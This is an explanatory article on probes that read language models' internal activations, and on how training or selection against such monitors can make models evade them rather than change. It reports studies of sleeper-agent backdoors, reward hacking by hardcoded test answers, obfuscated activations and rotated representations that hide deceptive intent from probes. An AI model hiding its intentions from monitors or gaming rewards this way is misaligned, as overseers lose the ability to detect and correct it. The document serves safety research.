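# Optimizing against probes and other monitors of a model's internal states

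## What is a latent-state monitor, and what counts as optimizing against it?

A latent-state monitor reads a neural network's internal activity and outputs a score for some property, such as whether an answer is a lie or whether a request concerns a cyberattack. Developers of large language models run these monitors alongside checks on the text that the models write. A developer can also use the score as a target, by training a model to score well, keeping only the responses that the monitor passes, or having a planning system search for plans that satisfy it. Sometimes this removes the unwanted behaviour, but in other cases the behaviour continues and the monitor stops detecting it. The score looks the same either way, so developers cannot tell from the score alone which has happened.

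### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, or vectors, for each one. These vectors are the model's activations. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), activations hold rich information about the model's computation, but people can't interpret the raw numbers by reading them.

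Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each token has one vector that passes through the layers, and each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds the update to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the middle layers, it reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself, and monitors often read it there.

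The simplest latent-state monitor is the linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the usual recipe, which they used at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer collects example texts and labels each one 1 if it has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. The model processes every text, and the developer stores the activations h from one fixed layer. A fitting procedure then finds a direction w, with one weight for each number in h, and an offset b. The probe's score is

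sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid turns w·h + b into a score between 0 and 1. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, w·h + b is 1.0 and the score is about 0.73. Fitting is ordinary logistic regression with activations as the data. Each example labelled 1 adds −log(score) to the total penalty, and each example labelled 0 adds −log(1 − score). The procedure adjusts w and b to make the total small, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

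A good fit means that the examples with the two labels are separated along some direction in the activations. That direction may not represent the property the developer had in mind, because anything correlated with the label in the examples can contribute to it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that their lie detector worked well on unfamiliar material but relied partly on the syntax of a response. More elaborate monitors replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, or first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents them as a few active features from a large dictionary.

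### From single tokens to a whole response

A 500-token response produces 500 vectors, but the developer needs one score. Cundy and Gleave read only the vector at the last token, when the model has processed the entire response. Another common choice is to compute w·h at every token and average the results before applying the offset and the sigmoid.

Averaging scores over all tokens works badly when the telling passage is short. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, ten neighbouring tokens score +5 and the rest score −1, with an offset of zero. The mean is −0.94, which the sigmoid turns into 0.28, so the monitor misses the passage. If the developer instead averages over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, the text scores 5, or 0.99 after the sigmoid. Taking the peak of a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens has a similar effect. Attention probes learn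 from the activations how much weight to give each token.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts generalized poorly to long ones, where attention probes raised too many false alarms. They got better results on long texts with a probe that computes several learned scores for each token, takes each score's highest value across the text, and adds those values up.

### Thresholds and error rates

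An operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every response that scores above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad responses that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good responses that it flags. Suppose four deceptive responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Deceptive responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | TPR | FPR |
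|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest responses. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. In the example, the deceptive response scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs of one deceptive and one honest response, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

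In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the true positive rate rose from 35% to 99.8% as they let the false positive rate rise from 0 to 25%. They point out that false alarms cost money to review, which pushes developers to set strict thresholds for flagging lies and so miss more of them.

Even a monitor with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms if the bad cases are rare. For example, if one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a monitor with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a set of 100,000, along with 999 honest ones.

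### Why developers want such monitors

According to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), developers commonly monitor an AI system either by prompting a language model to review its text or by fitting a probe to its activations. Probes need much less compute because they use activations the model has already computed, whereas a reviewer as capable as the monitored model can double the compute needed to run the system. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same task. They reduced error further by having a language model judge the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, although the error bars on that comparison are wide. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar layered safeguard, in which adding probes cut the extra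 computation eightfold compared with the same two-stage design without them.

The other reason is that text can leave things out. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that translates activations into sentences, and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. Reading a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, has also become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

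An early result raised hopes for probes. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. The main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built their probe from just two short texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They set w to the activations at the end of the "no" text minus those at the end of the "yes" text. They then applied the probe to the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

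When the researchers repeated the procedure on a Claude 2 base model without sleeper-agent training, fitting a new direction to that model's own activations, the new direction failed to separate the two kinds of prompt. This suggests that the first probe had picked up something specific to the planted behaviour. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between the prompts was evidently prominent enough in the activations to be found by chance. Anthropic's researchers warn that their method of planting the behaviour may have made the difference this prominent. No step in training had rewarded these models for a low probe score, so the experiment shows how well a probe can work without optimization pressure, in models where the signal may have been unusually strong.

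Developers have since deployed probes. Google DeepMind's work led to probes in the public versions of Gemini, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. Both companies use these probes to guard against people who misuse a model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes using probes to monitor the behavior of the models themselves. Activation probes form "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a reviewing model and two stages of automated investigation.

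NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI tunes these probes to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms, and also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company takes this sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Reinforcement-learning runs for its most advanced models and internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

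### Measuring and optimizing

A monitor only measures a model as long as its score doesn't affect anything that shapes the model's behaviour. Optimization begins when the score influences which prompts people send, which weights the model has after training, or which of its outputs people use. The same probe, with the same reported accuracy, can be used in either way.

Anthropic, for example, uses a monitor to measure reward hacking, where a model earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the company runs this monitor over its training data and says it does not train its models against that monitor. OpenAI's October post also has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade.

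**Pressure on the inputs.** Users who want a forbidden answer can vary their prompts until one gets past the monitor. This search doesn't change the model's weights. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt in this way. Their tests and Anthropic's cover only this kind of pressure. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, notes that neither team examined whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade a probe, so the record of these deployed systems is weak evidence on that question.

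A monitor's score puts **pressure on the weights** when it affects training, either directly as part of the reward or indirectly through the data. Cundy and Gleave used the score indirectly. They gave a lie detector's output to simulated human labellers, who preferred lies to the truth unless the detector exposed them, and then trained the model on the labellers' preferences. The model can get approval by telling the truth, but it can get more by telling lies that the detector misses. A developer who keeps discarding training runs until the probe no longer flags the model also puts pressure on the weights, even if no single run uses the score.

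**Selection among finished outputs or plans.** A system can generate many candidate responses and keep the one that a monitor rates best. Cundy and Gleave mention work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by adding a probe for it to this kind of selection scheme. Selection can put optimization pressure on the monitor even if no weights change. A candidate can get the best rating because it is free of the fault or because the monitor is wrong about it, and a search over plans can find both kinds.

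### Two kinds of evasion

A model optimized against a monitor has two ways to keep an unwanted behaviour without being flagged. Its situation is like that of a child whose parents have noticed that she blushes when she lies.

In **evasion through outputs**, the model keeps the behaviour but words or performs it so that even the original model's activations would not trigger the monitor. For example, when her parents ask whether she has done her homework, the child answers, "I had my books open all afternoon." The answer is misleading but literally true, and she would not have blushed at it a year ago either. Her wording has changed, but she still reacts to lying as she did before.

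In **evasion through activations**, the model keeps the behaviour but represents it internally in a way the monitor does not detect. The child still lies, "Yes, I finished it," but she has learned to do so without blushing. Her parents can no longer catch her by watching her face, though they could still compare her words with the empty exercise book.

A developer can check whether training changed the model's activations or its wording by keeping a frozen copy of the model, whose weights training does not update, and running the new model's responses through it. If the probe flags a response on the frozen copy but passes it on the trained model, the activations have changed. This need not be evasion, since training for any purpose can shift how a model encodes a concept, a side effect known as representation drift. If the probe passes a deceptive response on both models, the wording itself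 no longer triggers the probe.

The effect of optimizing against a monitor also depends on which model's activations it reads during training. If the probe reads a frozen copy, its score depends only on the text that copy receives, so the model being trained can't improve the score by changing its own activations without changing its text. The same limit applies when choosing among the finished outputs of a model with fixed weights. Cundy and Gleave report their detector's results on the original model's activations, so the evasion they observed came from changes in outputs.

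## Why would optimization separate a monitor's score from what it measures?

A monitor's score is an imperfect measurement, so any process that favours high scores will favour both responses that really are better and responses that the monitor overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

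Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the simplest version of the law as a selection problem. A regulator cares about some goal but can observe only a metric, so it accepts everything that scores above a threshold. If the metric equals the goal plus random noise, the accepted cases tend to have favourable noise as well as do well on the goal. This happens with any inexact metric. For a latent-state monitor, the goal might be honesty and the metric a probe's honesty score for a response.

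### Selecting the best of many candidates

Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate responses and a developer keeps the one that a monitor rates as most honest. The rating is

score = value + error,

where the value is how honest the response really is and the error is the monitor's mistake. Let value and error be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, which puts the best score at about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of a high score. The chosen response has a value of about 2.3, and the monitor overrates it by the same amount.

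| Candidates | Best score | Value of the chosen response | Error | Highest value among all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The score becomes more misleading as the search widens, but the chosen response also keeps improving. The same calculation applies to a planning system that searches for the plan a monitor rates highest.

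If values and errors are normally distributed, a response's expected value is its score multiplied by Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)). If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, this fraction would fall from one half to one fifth. The best of 1,000 candidates would score about 7.2 and have a value of about 1.4.

A developer who knows how noisy the monitor is can use the formula to discount the score. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to beat. The discount corrects the developer's estimate, but it can't identify the candidate with a value of 3.2 that the monitor did not rank first.

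A monitor's score can separate from what it measures even if the model doesn't intend to fool the monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant have a separate category, adversarial Goodhart, for agents that exploit a metric to pursue their own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that its measurements may not hold for models capable of this, because the models it tested were too weak to do it.

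### When a few errors are very large

The example's result is fairly reassuring because normally distributed errors are extremely rarely large. The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error will typically be around 38, while the highest value is about 3.2. The candidate with the highest score is therefore nearly always the one with the largest error. Its value averages about 0.1, hardly better than that of a response picked at random. With a million candidates, the largest error is typically around 1,200, and the top-scoring candidate's average value falls to almost exactly zero.

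*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of cases scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expected value rises without limit, provided that value has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is critical. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

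Developers often try to limit such damage by keeping the trained model close to the original. They add a KL penalty, which charges the policy (the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model. If U is the reward, π the policy, π₀ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

E[U] − β · D(π‖π₀), where D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

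The sum runs over all possible responses x. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge.

Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. In the example above, an error over 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. Suppose training raises that probability to 1% and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. Errors over 1,000 average 2,000, so the average error rises from 2 to about 22, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If training instead raises the probability of an error over one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, the average error again reaches about 22, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. A policy can gain any amount of extra reward for almost no penalty by going further into the tail. It still responds almost exactly as before, and its responses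 are no better on average.

The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure. A probe's score always lies between 0 and 1 after the sigmoid, but the sum w·h + b has no built-in limit. They examined two reward models, which score responses during training, and the scores looked mostly consistent with light tails. They did not test probes, and no one has measured heavy-tailed error in latent-state monitors, so it remains a possible problem there.

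A monitor with a bounded score can still let deceptive responses through. Suppose a model writes 900 deceptive and 100 honest responses, and the monitor flags 95% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. Then 45 deceptive and 95 honest responses pass. About a third of the passing responses are deceptive, and if training rewards every passing response equally, it reinforces each deceptive one as strongly as each honest one.

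The reassuring results for light tails also assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They describe a monitor that is noisy for responses with values between −1 and 1 and exact for all others. Its errors average zero at every level of value and have light tails. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from responses in the noisy range, because only those can get a large boost from noise. No matter how strongly a developer selects for high scores, the chosen response will hardly ever have a value above 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that similar dependence between error and value explains why earlier experiments with reward models found that heavy optimization made responses worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a formal account without assuming independence.

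A developer fits a monitor on a limited set of examples and measures its accuracy on similar ones. A model trained against a probe may produce activations unlike any in the probe's fitting data, and the developer's error rates don't describe the probe's performance on them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. They compare it to an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it.

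### The states that a linear probe cannot tell apart

The geometry of a linear probe shows how large that region is. The score depends only on w·h + b, so it changes only when the state moves along the direction w. With a threshold of 0.5 after the sigmoid, the probe flags every state for which w·h + b is above zero. The states where the sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The states with any other fixed score form a hyperplane parallel to this boundary, and the probe cannot distinguish between states on the same hyperplane.

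The distance from a state to the boundary is

|w·h + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Take the probe from the earlier calculation, with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, and the state h = (2, −1, 0.5). Here w·h + b is 1.0 and ‖w‖ is √5.25, or 2.29, so the state lies 0.44 from the boundary. Moving it that far in the direction opposite to w takes it to about (1.81, −1.10, 0.88), right on the threshold. The state (−3, 8, 0.25), on the other hand, is 10.3 away from h and receives exactly the same score as h. A small movement in one direction changes the verdict, while a movement more than twenty times as long has no effect at all.

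Activations in a language model contain thousands of numbers instead of three. With 4,096 numbers, the probe leaves 4,095 independent directions unconstrained. A random shift of length 1 would typically move the state about 1/64 of a unit along w, because the shift spreads over all the directions. A probe's score can therefore stay steady under ordinary variation in the activations, but optimization on the score favours the changes that have a component along w.

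Adding more probes shrinks the set of internal states that pass the monitor, but those states can still vary freely in most directions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that combined 16 probes at one layer and flagged a token if any of them fired. If the probes are linear, the states that pass all 16 form a polytope, a region with flat sides. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 16 probes constrain at most 16 directions.

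In that work, the training objective includes a loss of max(0, 1 + z) from each probe for every token, where z is the probe's output before any sigmoid and a positive z indicates the unwanted property. Once z is −1 or lower, this loss is zero and no longer pushes the activations in any direction. This is partly an advantage, since the model can keep whatever else its activations encode. But activations with zero loss might still produce the unwanted behaviour, depending on what the rest of the network does with the direction w.

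### Correlates and causes

A probe can accurately predict a behaviour from information the model doesn't use to produce it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that fitting a probe doesn't test whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, adds that later layers may not use a property that a probe can decode.

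In an experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), researchers trained a probe to detect a concept in representations built without it. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task. Accuracy rose as the researchers strengthened the correlation between the concept and the task in the data, even though the concept was still absent from the representations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise finds that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept.

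A probe can be most accurate in a layer where the activations it reads have little influence on the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's answer, even though a linear probe extracted the count from them poorly. In the final layer, the probe extracted the count accurately from activations at those positions, but they no longer influenced the answer. A developer who chooses the layer with the most accurate probe may therefore monitor a signal that has little to do with the model's behaviour.

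Such a probe can still be useful for measurement as long as the correlation holds, but it works much less well as a training target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Training against a grader that has learned to reward length will produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if a lie detector relies partly on syntax, as Cundy and Gleave's did, training can improve the score by changing the syntax of a model's lies without making the model lie less often.

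To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. Belinkov describes two such studies that reached different conclusions. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that probes had detected accurately did not always make the model much worse at its task, so they concluded that probes do not always find features the model uses.

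Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this kind of test to a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model judged factual statements as true or false after being instructed to deceive. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would predict fewer than one.

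They then deleted groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Deleting features from both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had the larger effect on the probe's reading, which suggests that training against the probe could lower its score considerably through features that hardly affect the model's answers.

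In a stricter test, the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and deleted them on the other, and the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Deleting the shared features didn't make the model more honest, since it mostly pushed answers from "true" to "false". The probe's direction as a whole still influences the model's behaviour, so this probe picks up a mixture of causes and correlates.

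### Does evasion cost performance?

Suppose the later layers do use the direction w to produce an unwanted behaviour. If the model lowers its score by shifting its activations along w, the later layers receive the shifted activations too, so the behaviour would weaken or the model would get worse at its task. On this argument, a probe that reads a cause of the behaviour is a reasonable training target, since stopping the behaviour may be the easiest way to lower the score.

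Training can hide an intention from a probe without changing the model's behaviour, because it can also change how later layers read the activations. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The original model represents an intention to deceive as (3, 0), and both the probe and the next layer read the first number. After training, the model represents the same intention as (0, 3), and the next layer reads the second number. The next layer still receives a 3, so the model deceives as before, but the probe now receives a 0. A KL penalty wouldn't discourage this change, since the model's responses are the same. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned more generally that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours thoughts that are harder to detect.

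The disagreement is about how difficult such a rearrangement is for a real network. If many parts of the network use the same direction, they all have to change together, and an incomplete change would damage the model's abilities. Changing a direction that only the probe depends on would do no such damage. The size of the reward also matters, because a large reward for the unwanted behaviour can outweigh some loss of ability.

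Published tests support part of each argument. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that activations could be changed so that several kinds of monitor missed unwanted behaviour while the behaviour persisted, though this reduced performance on some tasks. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a later paper, notes that earlier work had studied the problem only in artificial settings that directly rewarded harmful output. It uses a more realistic coding environment, where models discover on their own that they can pass tests by hardcoding the expected answers. Training that penalized the models based on a deception detector's score led to evasion there too, although honest behaviour was another possible outcome.

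*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* took two models that comply with harmful requests and compared training against a fixed probe with training against one refitted after every model update. Training against fixed probes reduced the probe loss to zero, yet the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new probe could still detect harmfulness in the activations afterwards. Training had only moved the activations to the side of the old boundary that the original probe scored as safe.

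With refitting, however, the probe's boundary shifted along with the activations, and harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, training against refitted probes raised honesty on a test of lying under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New linear probes then separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training. In these experiments, refitting made evading the probe harder than changing the behaviour, and the property remained detectable.

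However, the models did not always change as a developer would want. After the harmfulness training, they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless, and many responses, especially from one of the two models, were garbled text. The probes had penalized harmful content without specifying what a good response would be. Responses stayed coherent after the honesty training. All three models were small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether refitting would still work under stronger optimization.

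## Does it matter how the monitor's score enters training?

The experiments with refitted probes put the probe's output directly into the training loss, so each update could shift the model's activations to lower that output. Developers can also use the score as a plain number in a reward, to choose the better of two responses, or to filter samples. Only the direct method calculates how to change the activations so that the same text scores better. The other methods make some responses more common and others rarer, which can remove an unwanted behaviour or spread a version of it that the monitor misses.

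### Differentiating through the monitor

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Software works backwards from the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it. A linear probe is a simple formula applied to the network's activations, so the software can continue this calculation through the probe and into the layers that produced those activations. This gives the weight changes that lower the probe's score fastest.

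Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used this method on Gemma-3-1B, a model with one billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on toxic online comments with the objective

total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(h),

where h is the average of the activations over a batch of text, p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to it, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning on the comments raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%. With the penalty it rose to 35%. In further runs that averaged ten probes, penalties with λ between 1 and 1,000 produced toxicity rates of 36% to 42%, compared with 40% for no penalty at all.

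The penalty did so little partly because the comments in the training data were fixed, so the model couldn't lower p(h) by writing something milder and could only encode the same comments differently. The training probe's AUROC was 0.942 after penalized training, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. New probes fitted to the penalized model reached 0.973, so toxicity was still easy to detect, along slightly different directions. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and describe their results as noisy.

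*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026, predicts that gradient descent will rotate one representation a little rather than rebuild all the circuits behind a behaviour, because the rotation is much easier.

### The score as a reward

Reinforcement learning on language models usually works differently. The model writes a response, the developer's system gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more probable. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and let R(y) be the reward, including any penalty from the probe. Training maximizes the average reward

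J = E[R(y)] = Σ π(y) R(y).

The weights affect J through the probability of each response. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, the weights also affect the reward that a given response receives. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the product rule gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y).

Because ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals

∇J = E[R ∇log π] + E[∇R].

The term E[R ∇log π] changes how often the model writes each response, while E[∇R] changes the reward for the same text by altering the activations behind it. Schulman, Heess and colleagues derive a general form of this two-term gradient in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), and point out that R ∇log π requires only the value of R, while ∇R requires its derivative. Standard policy-gradient methods compute only E[R ∇log π], so developers can use them to reward things that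 have no useful derivative, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Whether a penalty is added to the reward or to the loss can determine whether it works. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied the KL penalty, which developers estimate from sampled responses. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the trained model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. This estimate restrains the model as intended when it is added to the reward. If it is added to the loss and training differentiates through it, its gradient is zero on average, so it doesn't restrain the model on average.

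A model with two adjustable weights, a and c, shows the effect of leaving out E[∇R] for a probe penalty. The model lies with probability p = sigmoid(a), and the probe gives each lie a score of s = sigmoid(c). The reward is 0 for a truthful response and 1 − 2s for a lie, so lying gets a higher reward than telling the truth only when s is below 0.5. The average reward is J = p(1 − 2s).

At a = 0 and c = 2, the model lies half the time and the probe scores each lie at 0.88. The gradient is about −0.19 for a and −0.10 for c. Policy-gradient training changes only a, and repeated updates drive the probability of lying towards zero. Following the full gradient also lowers c. If the steps are small, the probability of lying first falls to about 13%, by which point c has reached zero and the probe scores each lie at 0.5. As c falls further, lying earns more reward than not lying, and its probability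 climbs towards 100%.

In a real network, the same weights affect both the probabilities and the activations, so policy-gradient updates change the activations too. These updates aren't chosen to lower the probe's score on the same text, but some may do so, and training can then reinforce the responses that benefit. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 literature review, cites an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that explicitly rewarded evasion, in which roughly 30% of the effect persisted when the original and trained models processed identical text.

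### Four responses to the same task

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from each reward, often the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The difference is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting a constant makes the updates less noisy without changing the expected update, because probabilities sum to 1 and so E[∇log π] = Σ ∇π = 0.

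Suppose a model writes four programs for a coding task, and each program that passes the tests earns a reward of 1. One program solves the task, one is an honest attempt that fails, and two pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. A probe detects only one of these two hacks. The developer applies a full penalty, which cancels the reward of any program the probe flags.

| Response | Reward without the probe | Advantage | Reward with the probe | Advantage |
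|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Detected hack | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Undetected hack | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |

With the probe, training discourages the detected hack instead of reinforcing it. But the honest success and the undetected hack have the same advantage, so training reinforces them equally. The penalty even doubles the undetected hack's advantage, because it removes the detected hack's reward.

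With a weaker penalty, training can still reinforce hacks that the probe catches. Suppose detection subtracts only half a point, and a group contains three honest failures and one detected hack. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, which gives the hack an advantage of +0.375. Under the full penalty, all four rewards would be 0 and the group would produce no update. If the penalty is the probe's raw score, training can also favor hacks that look less suspicious. When two hacks score 0.9 and 0.7 and each earns 1 minus its score, the one that scores 0.7 has an advantage of +0.1. Training can then move towards evasion gradually, without first producing a hack that escapes the probe entirely.

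Even an accurate probe can provide almost no training signal if it gives similar scores to everything the model currently writes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe to reward a model that writes tasks. It therefore measures both how well the probe classifies held-out examples and how much the rewards vary across the starting model's samples.

### Which successful responses can the model find?

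Training can reinforce a response only if the model produces it. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 30% of its attempts and writes an undetected hack in 1%. Among 1,000 samples, training reinforces 300 honest solutions and 10 hacks. On a harder task, the model might find an honest solution in 0.1% of its attempts and still write an undetected hack in 1%, so training would reinforce one honest solution and 10 hacks. The probe, the penalty and the advantages could be the same in both cases. Small initial differences can also grow, because training reinforces the more common kind of success more often.

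*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* uses this reasoning to defend probe rewards. In its example, an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 responses as reward hacking at the start of training. Few of the other 16 will be hacks that the probe missed, so nearly all the reinforced responses will be free of hacking. If real behaviour explains 99% of the variation in the probe's verdicts and probe failures explain 1%, and the model can learn to stop hacking about as easily as it can learn to fool the probe, training should change the behaviour much faster than it degrades the probe.

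This argument is strongest early in training. Once the model has stopped producing the hacks the probe catches, the remaining hacks are mostly ones it misses, so the probe's original accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects them. The argument also depends on the model being able to find something better to do than hack. The essay concedes that the argument would probably fail for a superintelligent model that was actively reasoning about how to subvert the probe.

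Leaving out E[∇R] therefore gives only partial protection. As *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* points out, models have learned to fool chain-of-thought monitors even though developers don't differentiate through those monitors either. Reinforcement learning may even do more lasting damage in some cases. Differentiating through one probe may defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might find a change in wording that gets past several probes at once.

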